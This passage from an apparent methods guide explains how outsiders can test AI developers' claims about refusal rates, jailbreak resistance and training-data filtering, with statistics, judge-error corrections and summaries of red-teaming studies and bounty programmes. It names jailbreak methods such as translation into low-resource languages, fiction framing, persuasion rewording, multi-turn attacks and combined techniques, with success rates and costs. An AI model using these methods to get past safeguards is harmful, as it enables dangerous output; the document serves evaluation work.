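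Members of the public can test only the models they have access to. When OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, only a small group of trusted partners could use the model, a restriction the US government had requested. Everyone else could read the claims but not test them. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that Astra also went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Such a short delay matters little for most checks. But the public may never get access to a model that a company keeps for internal use, or to a "helpful-only" version trained without the usual refusals.

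This gap can hide an inflated claim. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had improved Llama 4's benchmark results by testing an internal version instead of the one it released. Forlini recalls that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results. Outsiders could test the released model and find lower scores, but they couldn't test the internal one to learn why.

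The terms of service restrict testing further. OpenAI's 2025 terms barred users from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's 2025 policy barred jailbreaking for harmful output without its permission. Google's policy barred getting around safety filters but allowed for exceptions on scientific and educational grounds. OpenAI also barred automated extraction of output, so scripting thousands of queries to the consumer app is risky. These rules change, so a checker should save the version in force on the day of the test. All three companies have offered researchers API credits, but the credits do not in themselves give permission to attack safeguards.

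*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), is the best-known proposal for protecting such work. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise may matter more day to day, because a suspended account can end a study before anyone goes to court. Neither promise would stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or give researchers access to an unreleased model.

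## Re-measuring a published refusal rate

Suppose a developer states that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests. Anyone with an account can test this by sending harmful requests and counting the refusals. Even after fixing the model version and separating the service's blocks from the model's own refusals, the checker has to decide what to count, which requests to send, how many to send, how often to repeat each one and who judges the answers. Any of these choices can change the measured rate by more than one percentage point.

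### What developers count

Developers often measure something other than refusals. The main figure in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card is a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's safety policies. A model can stay within those policies without refusing, for instance by answering only the harmless part of a question. Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate" on requests that violate its rules. In August 2025 the rate was 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for Opus 4.

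The definition matters most for answers that are neither a refusal nor full compliance. When SecureBio asked the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra for help with evading DNA screening, the model sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and then went on helping. SecureBio noted that the same help could work for a harmful sequence. A checker who counts refusals would record a failure, while one who looks for dangerous sequences in the answer might record a success. A checker testing the developer's figure has to use the developer's definition, but can report a stricter count separately.

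An overall percentage also depends on the mix of topics. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI listed scores in eleven categories for the "thinking" version. They ranged from 85.9% for harassment to 100% for extremism, with a simple average of 94.5%. A checker who wrote mostly harassment prompts would get a lower figure than that average, even if every category score was correct.

### Choosing prompts when the developer's set is private

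OpenAI derived its main benchmark from real conversations, so an outside checker probably won't have access to it. Academic test sets such as AdvBench and HarmBench are public, so other people can repeat the check, but developers may have trained their models to refuse those exact requests. Many of the requests are also blunt, such as a demand for a bomb-making tutorial, and a model that refuses them may still answer a subtler version.

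Writing new prompts avoids the first problem. The checker can take the categories from the developer's usage policy, write the same number of requests for each, and have a second person confirm that the policy forbids them before sending any. If the developer publishes scores by category, the checker should compare each category separately.

The checker can also send the new prompts to an older model that the developer scored on the same benchmark, to see whether they are easier or harder than the private ones. If the older model does far better on the checker's prompts than in the developer's table, the checker's prompts are probably easier. The published scores for both models should come from the same card, because OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

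This comparison has a weakness when the developer builds its benchmark from an older model's failures, as OpenAI did. Suppose two models each consistently fail on 5% of requests, and their failures are independent. On a benchmark made only of the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one about 95%, although they are equally safe overall. Fresh prompts would show no difference. A checker who finds a smaller improvement than the developer reported should consider this explanation before suspecting an error.

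### How many requests to send

If the true refusal rate is 99%, 500 requests should produce about five violations. Ten or more would occur only about 3% of the time, so the checker can write down "ten or more" as the result that counts against the claim. One or none would occur about 4% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the rate is at least 99%. Two to nine violations would be consistent with the claim but wouldn't confirm it.

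Suppose the judge records 485 refusals and 15 violations, an observed refusal rate of 97%. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result reasonably well:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.97), *n* is the number of requests (500) and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The centre of the interval is 0.9738/1.0077, or 96.6%, and the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. The interval runs from about 95.1% to 98.2%, which excludes 99%. If the true rate were 99%, a check of this size would find 15 or more violations only about once in 5,000 times.

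The simpler formula in most textbooks, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives nearly the same answer here but fails close to 0% or 100%. If the model refused all 500 requests, the formula would give a margin of zero, even though 500 refusals are not enough to establish that the model always refuses. The Wilson interval would run from 99.2% to 100%.

When a test finds no violations, the rule of three is even easier to use. It estimates the highest plausible violation rate as 3 divided by the number of requests, so zero violations in 500 requests rule out rates above about 0.6% at 95% confidence. The Wilson interval allows rates up to 0.8% because it splits the 5% risk of error between its two ends, while the rule of three puts it all at the upper end.

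These formulas assume that the results are independent. Sending 50 requests ten times each also produces 500 answers, but the ten answers to one request tend to be similar. In the worst case they are identical, and the checker has only 50 independent results. The Wilson interval for 49 refusals out of 50 runs from 89.5% to 99.6%, which is too wide to be much of a test of a 99% claim. Measuring a rate near 99% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 different requests.

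### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The result of 15 violations seems to refute the developer's claim. But few checkers read hundreds of answers themselves, and the judge is usually another language model, which makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates:

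corrected violation rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

The catch rate is the share of true violations that the judge flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. The judge flagged 3% of the 500 answers. If it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, the corrected violation rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. The model therefore probably produced about six violations, of which the judge caught five, and the judge also flagged about ten of the 494 safe answers. The corrected refusal rate is 98.9%, so the test no longer appears to refute the published rate.

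This conclusion depends heavily on the false-flag rate. At 1%, the corrected violation rate would be 2.2%, and at 3% it would be zero. With the correction applied to both ends of the Wilson interval, the refutation stands if the judge wrongly flags fewer than about 0.9% of safe answers. A checker who estimated the 2% rate from two mistakes in 100 safe answers couldn't rule out a rate that low, because the Wilson interval for two in 100 runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. Twenty mistakes in 1,000 would rule it out, because the interval would narrow to between 1.3% and 3.1%.

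Lee and colleagues provide a single interval that combines uncertainty about the model and the judge. If people had labelled 100 violations and 100 safe answers to measure the judge, the interval for the true violation rate would run from 0% to about 4.5%. The result would then be consistent with refusal rates of both 99% and 96%. Lee and colleagues also recommend dividing the labelling unevenly, with nearly all of it going to safe answers when violations are rare, because the false-flag rate then contributes most of the uncertainty.

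With only 15 flags, a checker can read them all and discard the false ones. The checker would still need to read a random sample of the other 485 answers to look for violations the judge missed.

The correction is less reliable with a poor judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate are close, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. The paper also notes that reusing a judge's error rates for another model assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on both. A checker should therefore measure the judge's error rates on answers from the model under test.

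*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment. Because its judge flags too much, the paper presents the uncorrected estimate as part of the main result and the corrected one as a sensitivity analysis. This makes sense for refusal rates too, because it shows readers how much of the conclusion comes from the correction. Small labelling changes can also matter. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), changing seven of 600 labels would have erased the difference between two test conditions.

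A judge that misses violations creates the opposite problem, and correcting for it requires human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language-model judge for agents that handle transactions and found that it recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a judge caught 20% of individual violations, zero flags in 500 answers would rule out only violation rates above about 3%, compared with 0.6% for a judge that caught every violation. If the catch rate is unknown, zero flags put no upper limit on the violation rate.

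### How far judges can disagree

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, published in October, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of judge can matter. They tried eight ways of getting past refusals on three open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, and scored the answers with three judges. The first counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrases from a list of refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, with a written rubric that gives refusals zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are.

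| Test | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests translated into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu or Guarani | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Requests set inside a science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Requests reworded with persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unchanged requests to Llama 2, one answer each | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unchanged requests to Llama 2, 100 answers each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

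The percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of requests for which a judge decided the model had given harmful help. The first three rows combine the results for the three models.

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks by the phrase list and the least successful by the rubric. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers from one model, Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains neither a refusal phrase nor harmful help. The classifier scored translation much higher than the rubric did and the other two attacks much lower, so it wasn't consistently stricter or more lenient.

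Nguyen and colleagues did not check their rubric judge against independent human labels, so the judge's 2.7% may not be the true figure. The models were also small, and two of them, Llama 2 and Vicuna, date from 2023, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often GPT-6.2 Astra or a current Claude model would comply. The problem with the phrase list applies to any model, though, because it comes from the scoring.

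Phrase lists can still be useful for ranking models. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) scored 79 models with both a phrase list and a language-model judge, and the two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.86. But a scoring method that doubled every model's true rate would still correlate perfectly with the true rates, so checking a specific figure, such as 99%, requires a method that gets the rates right as well as the ranking.

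### Repeated attempts

A refusal rate usually describes one attempt at each request, but a user who is refused can try again. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of producing a violation, the chance of at least one violation in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a constant 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 400.

This calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of failure. Suppose instead that a model always answers the same one in every 100 harmful requests and never answers the rest. It also refuses 99% of requests on a single attempt, but after 90 attempts at each request it still answers only 1% of them. The published figure is the same for both models, but a checker can distinguish them by sending each request many times and recording each request's results separately.

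Nguyen and colleagues tried this with Llama 2. When they sent each of the 50 requests once, without any attack, none of the three judges flagged a violation. They then collected 100 answers to each request at an ordinary randomness setting, and the rubric judge flagged at least one violation for half of the requests. These results are compatible. If every answer had a 0.7% chance of being a violation, about half of the requests would produce at least one in 100 attempts, but a single round of 50 would produce none about 71% of the time.

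Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would, over 50 attempts, mark about 39.5% of requests as failures even if the model never gave harmful help. Such errors could in principle explain much of the 50% figure for Llama 2. Nguyen and colleagues read the answers themselves and put the figure at about 42%, which suggests that most of the violations were real, but they describe that review as informal.

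Developers' cards can contain both per-attempt and per-request figures. OpenAI's 99.79% for resistance to hidden instructions is an average over individual queries. In its tests of multi-turn jailbreaks, which are deliberate attacks on safeguards, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids harmful help in all *n* attempts. A checker who compares a per-attempt result with a published per-request result, or the reverse, will find a mismatch even if both measurements are correct.

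### Wrongly refused harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate, so a checker should also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The checker can pair each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same subject and similar vocabulary, such as a request for help poisoning somebody and a question about how investigators identify a poison. If the model refuses both kinds equally often, it is probably reacting to the topic rather than the intent.

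Developers do report this trade-off. Anthropic has used separate sets of violating and harmless requests, and added harder versions of both to a card in early 2026. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also had a higher over-refusal rate. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark also scores models on both refusing hazardous biology questions and answering harmless ones.

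Published over-refusal rates can be so low that a small check provides little evidence about them. Anthropic gave a rate of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1, with a margin of 0.09 percentage points. If that is an ordinary 95% margin, the company must have used between 3,000 and 4,500 answers. An outsider who sends 500 harmless requests and sees no refusals has not confirmed the figure, because a model with four times that rate would also refuse none of them about 20% of the time.

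### What a mismatch refutes

Suppose a developer publishes a refusal rate of 99%, and a checker using fresh prompts finds 97% after correcting for the judge's errors. The developer may still have reported its own measurement correctly, and the checker could show otherwise only with the developer's prompts, settings and judge. The result does count against the broader claim that many readers take from the figure, that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests in general. That claim doesn't specify a population of requests, so the checker should state which version the result refutes, such as "at least 99% of plainly worded requests in these eight categories".

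OpenAI tests on hard conversations with its safeguards off, so a higher refusal rate on the public product does little to confirm or refute its figure. A clearly lower rate is more serious, because those test conditions can't explain it.

In that case, the checker should first reread the flagged answers and check the control prompts for signs that the model changed during the test. The checker should then send the flagged exchanges to the developer and ask how its own judge scores them. If the developer's judge scores as acceptable answers that human reviewers consider violations, the two sides disagree about the definition or the scoring, and the same problem may have inflated the published figure. If the developer's judge also flags them, the developer's test set probably contained too few requests like the ones that led to these answers.

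## Testing claims that safeguards resist attack

A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses a particular set of requests. A robustness claim, such as "our safeguards resist jailbreaks", also covers whatever attackers do to get past a refusal, including methods nobody has invented yet. Outsiders can't test those methods, so they can't confirm such a claim in general. They can refute it by finding an attack that works, or estimate how much effort it would take to find one.

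A model can refuse reliably in one kind of test and much less reliably in another. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* tests 15 models against single-message attacks and attacks spread over several messages. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 2.19% of the single-message tests and 11.16% of the longer ones. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. Three Amazon models did better in the longer tests.

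Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured the effect of attacks directly. MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The team sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first unchanged and then altered with known jailbreak techniques, and calculated a "resilience gap":

resilience gap = safe-response rate on unchanged requests − safe-response rate under attack

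Unsafe responses rose by an average of 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. This average gives every attack equal weight, but a real attacker would keep using whichever worked best. If ten of the eleven attacks in the analysis always failed and one always succeeded, the average success rate would be only 9%.

Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, meaning they responded more safely under attack. This may be because they detect the form of a jailbreak and reject the prompt regardless of what it requests. A checker can test for this by applying the same attacks to harmless requests.

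Composite scores can make robustness harder to see. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that gives models higher scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common attacks, so two models could have the same score but differ considerably in robustness.

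### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so it is more useful to an attacker than getting one harmful answer by chance. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues searched for universal jailbreaks in four leading models for a project of FAR.AI, a non-profit research group (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and could combine them in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500 by hand. An "attempt" in this study therefore means a combination that the researchers could try on many requests, not a single message.

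The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Trying every combination on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 tests per model, so the researchers screened the combinations in three stages:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 different requests in the same domain and again kept those that worked on at least half.
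3. They tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them in at least one domain.

| Model | Found in 1,000 random attempts | Found in 500 expert-guided attempts | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
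| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert did not tailor the combinations to any model, so a determined attacker might do better.

The results also varied by domain. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, while expert guidance found ten for Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four domains. A claim by its developer that the new model had stronger safeguards would have been true only for biology.

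Timm and colleagues also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably elicit operational help with these threats. The standard covers only weaknesses that developers could fix with publicly described defences already in use at other companies. Failing it therefore refutes a claim to state-of-the-art safeguards, but passing doesn't show that a model is secure. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), likewise describes the leaderboard as a minimum bar rather than proof of security.

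### What zero in 1,000 attempts supports

If none of 1,000 random attempts succeed, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore compatible with up to about 300,000 working jailbreaks in the pool of 100 million combinations.

Errors by FAR.AI's automated judge weaken the result further. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed ones as successful. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, and it would need to work on about 98% to reach the 75% threshold. The miss rate may well be lower for the strongest jailbreaks, whose successes are probably easier to recognise. But FAR.AI could not measure the miss rate for Claude or GPT models, because its human-labelled sample contained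 no successful attacks on either.

The 500 expert-guided attempts, though fewer, are better evidence about skilled attackers. The same combinations succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones against Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is informative that none succeeded against the other two models. However, one expert chose all the combinations, and another might have chosen differently.

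Neither search covered attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left these out because of their cost, but acknowledge that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5, Davies reported a 100% success rate across the frontier models that one specialist team had tested, although the attacks had become much harder. Those models are older than the ones FAR.AI tested, but the talk is a good reason not to conclude from a failed search that no successful attack exists.

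### Estimating the cost of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's figures of $58 and $278 are simple averages: the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and stops after finding it. In simplified form:

expected cost = cost of testing one combination × (combinations tried / successes) × correction for near-duplicates

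The correction raises the estimate when the successful combinations are variations on one idea, because an attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

If the search finds no successes, the formula divides by zero, so Timm and colleagues replace the number of successes with 3.0. This is the largest expected number of successes that would still leave at least a 5% chance of finding none (−ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0). For example, testing 1,000 combinations at $10 each without a success would give a lower bound of about $3,300 ($10 × 1,000/3).

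Their own bound is $14,200, which they describe as the least an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. But the method gives a lower bound only on the *average* cost of a random search, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would need about 333 attempts on average but would have a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100 (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰).

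The researchers give the same figure, $14,200, for every model and domain in which they found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology. Readers therefore can't use that figure to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The finite estimates depend heavily on the method. The launch post gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, while the estimate for an attacker who stops at the first success is $206. Varying the number of screening requests and the strictness of the screening moved the typical cost between $120 and $925 for Grok 4.5, and between $285 and $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break under every setting, so the ranking is much more reliable than the prices.

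The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. An attacker without them would have to build or obtain similar ones. But a skilled attacker might need far fewer attempts.

### Newer models and public challenges

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, covers some of the latest models released since July. It reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it is 2.9% and 6.2%. A single break is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak, so these figures don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

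Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public contests. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched them in October with $300,000 in prizes. In the challenge that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and broke a model's safeguards in 157,308 of them (2.8%). The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once.

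If participants divided their attempts roughly evenly among the models, they broke the safeguards of even the most resistant model hundreds of times, which is enough to refute any claim that those safeguards can't be broken. The results are less useful for measuring improvement, because the next challenge will attract different people who have learned from this one. Results from FAR.AI's fixed set of combinations are easier to compare across models, but people can try attacks that no fixed set includes.

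### What a developer's own bounty shows

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company said an outside bounty programme lasting more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek.

The rule of three also applies to hours of testing, if participants find jailbreaks at a roughly constant rate. Finding no jailbreaks in 1,000 hours rules out a rate above about one per 333 hours, at 95% confidence. Ten people with the same skills could together work 333 hours in a week, so the result doesn't rule out such a group finding about one jailbreak a week. Its value also depends on how skilled the participants were and what counted as success.

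Developers define a successful attack differently. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which announced an earlier bounty, defines a universal jailbreak as one that "consistently bypasses" the safety measures across many topics, but gives no percentage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires one prompt that gets answers to all five of its biology questions without triggering moderation. If results were independent, a jailbreak that worked on each question 75% of the time, FAR.AI's threshold, would get answers to all five in a single run only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.237).

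OpenAI also selects the participants and puts their prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6 to the programme (*Bio bug bounty*, 2026). A larger reward should attract more effort, but outsiders can't count the failed attempts or learn about a success unless OpenAI publishes them. A reported success refutes the claim that no such jailbreak exists, but outsiders can't conclude anything from a lack of reports.

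A bounty can also test for a different kind of attack from the one that later causes trouble. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 soon after its launch, following a report of a jailbreak. According to F5's *Adversarial tales*, Anthropic complied but argued that the jailbreak was narrow, not universal, and that every deployed model has similar weaknesses. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of tests, though it also flags some legitimate coding requests.

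The bounty result concerned universal jailbreaks, so a narrow one doesn't contradict it. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and shows little about how the classifier would handle others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* includes a timeline of these changes, which came after the bounty but before FAR.AI tested the model.

Developers and outsiders can disagree about whether an attack worked. Kovacs, a SecurityWeek journalist, reports that after a researcher shared examples of an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. To settle such a dispute, an outsider would need the full outputs, evidence of which model produced them, and an expert to judge how dangerous they were.

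Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for jailbreak severity. The scale would score how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily the attacker could turn it into a weapon, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. Cost estimates such as FAR.AI's mainly address ease of discovery.

### Withholding attacks and reproducing results

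Outsiders need the original attacks to repeat any of these tests exactly, but publishing those attacks could help attackers. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Publication can also spoil the test if developers train their models on the prompts.

Secrecy also prevents readers from checking whether the attacks were competently built and whether the judge scored the responses correctly. Other groups accept the risks of openness for this reason, and JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark, requires people who submit results to release their attacks.

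Maple and colleagues publish the categories of attack, the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and each model's overall resilience gap. They withhold the prompts, the code and the identity of the specific attacks, but keep complete records that authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see. They also withhold each model's results for individual types of harm, because they can't yet give reliable margins of error for them.

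This is a reasonable compromise, but its value depends on who gets access. So far, a member organisation of MLCommons has reviewed how the team implemented the attacks. That could catch mistakes, but a review by someone unconnected to the consortium would be more convincing. FAR.AI similarly offers its unredacted report on request to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers.

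Anyone can download the eight models that MLCommons tested and try other attacks on them. A different result would not show that the published success rate of 18.65% is wrong, because the attacks would be different. An authorised reviewer could check the published rate by re-running a random sample of the original attacks and having people score the responses.

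## Checking what was filtered out of the training data

When OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, it wrote that it had "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training, especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of words. Filtering at this stage is appealing because nobody can jailbreak a model into revealing something it never learned.

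Many readers will take three claims from OpenAI's sentence: the company ran a filter, the filter removed the dangerous documents, and the model therefore lacks the knowledge. Company records can show whether the filter ran. Judging what it removed requires access to the data. Anyone with the model can at least begin to test what it knows. Any of the claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a filter can run but miss half its targets, and a small model can lack the knowledge without any filtering.

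### What developers disclose about filtering

Most current statements are vaguer than that one. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". For Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", and its entries on training data do not mention weapons. Anthropic treats all three models as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it is not claiming that filtering removed this knowledge.

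The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering for "harmful content", but the steps it lists remove duplicates, personal data and sexual material. Detection tailored to individual harms is planned but not yet in place.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that no frontier developer that mentioned such filtering gave precise details of what it filtered, how, how much, or how it evaluated the result. These details are worth requesting from any developer. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the big labs could certainly filter this way, "and who knows if they do it". A reviewer with the filter's code, its settings, and document counts from before and after filtering could probably establish quickly whether a lab does.

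### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), they must give the amount of text, images, audio and video in very broad ranges, name the large public datasets they used, list the web domains that supplied the most content, and describe their use of user data and AI-generated data. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

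The template's only required field on removing dangerous material covers content illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Most published virology is legal, so a developer can complete the template without mentioning virology. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether specific content went into the training data.

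OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, names one public dataset (Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages) and describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety". It does not mention biological or chemical weapons. Under illegal content, OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, without saying that it used either. In the part of the template meant for domain names, OpenAI gives categories such as academic and patent repositories.

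The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reviewed the available summaries as enforcement began. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), it reports that no developer named the websites it had crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not give the version. Common Crawl is a public archive, so an outsider who knew which version a developer used could search it for hazardous papers and learn what the filter had to catch.

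By early December 2026 the lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency* page. OpenAI's open-weight model, the one with the biosecurity claim, is among the 46. GPT-6 Astra's summary earned a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The grades are based on 242 criteria developed in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The graders don't see the training data, so even a top grade would show only that a developer had filled in the form well.

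A summary of the training data can occasionally refute a claim, for instance by listing a dataset that the developer said it had excluded, but it can't confirm that the developer filtered out weapons material.

### Whether the filter caught the right documents

Developers sometimes publish a filter's accuracy, but a good score on test documents may not carry over to real data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) tested several classifiers on synthetic documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A much smaller, specially trained model scored 0.94. The researchers then filtered real training data with the small model, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model trained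 on the result did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small model alone worked better than using both. Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic documents were too unlike real ones.

A reviewer with access to the data could sample the documents that passed the filter, though random sampling is inefficient. Suppose 0.1% of 500 million documents are hazardous and the filter catches 95% of them. About 25,000 hazardous documents remain, or one in 20,000. A reviewer who reads 1,000 documents at random has about a 5% chance of finding one. By the rule of three, the reviewer would have to read about 60,000 documents and find none hazardous to rule out a rate that high.

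A reviewer can work more efficiently by reading only documents that contain suspicious terms. In the data that O'Brien and colleagues used, about 8.4% of documents contained at least two terms from their list. If every missed document were in that group, reading about 5,000 of them would provide the same assurance. The reviewer would still overlook hazardous text that avoids the listed terms. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also notes that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so filtering out whole documents can remove a lot of good text.

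### Membership inference

An outsider without access to the training data can try membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training set. Models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better than comparable new text. But some texts are easy to predict anyway, so the tester needs to know how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it.

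The strongest methods answer that by training reference models. The tester trains many of them on random halves of a pool of texts, so that any given text is in the training data of some and not of others. The tester then measures the target model's prediction error on the text, *ℓ*, and calculates

score = *P*(*ℓ* | the model trained on the text) / *P*(*ℓ* | the model did not)

A score well above 1 suggests that the text was in the training set, and a score of 1 is uninformative.

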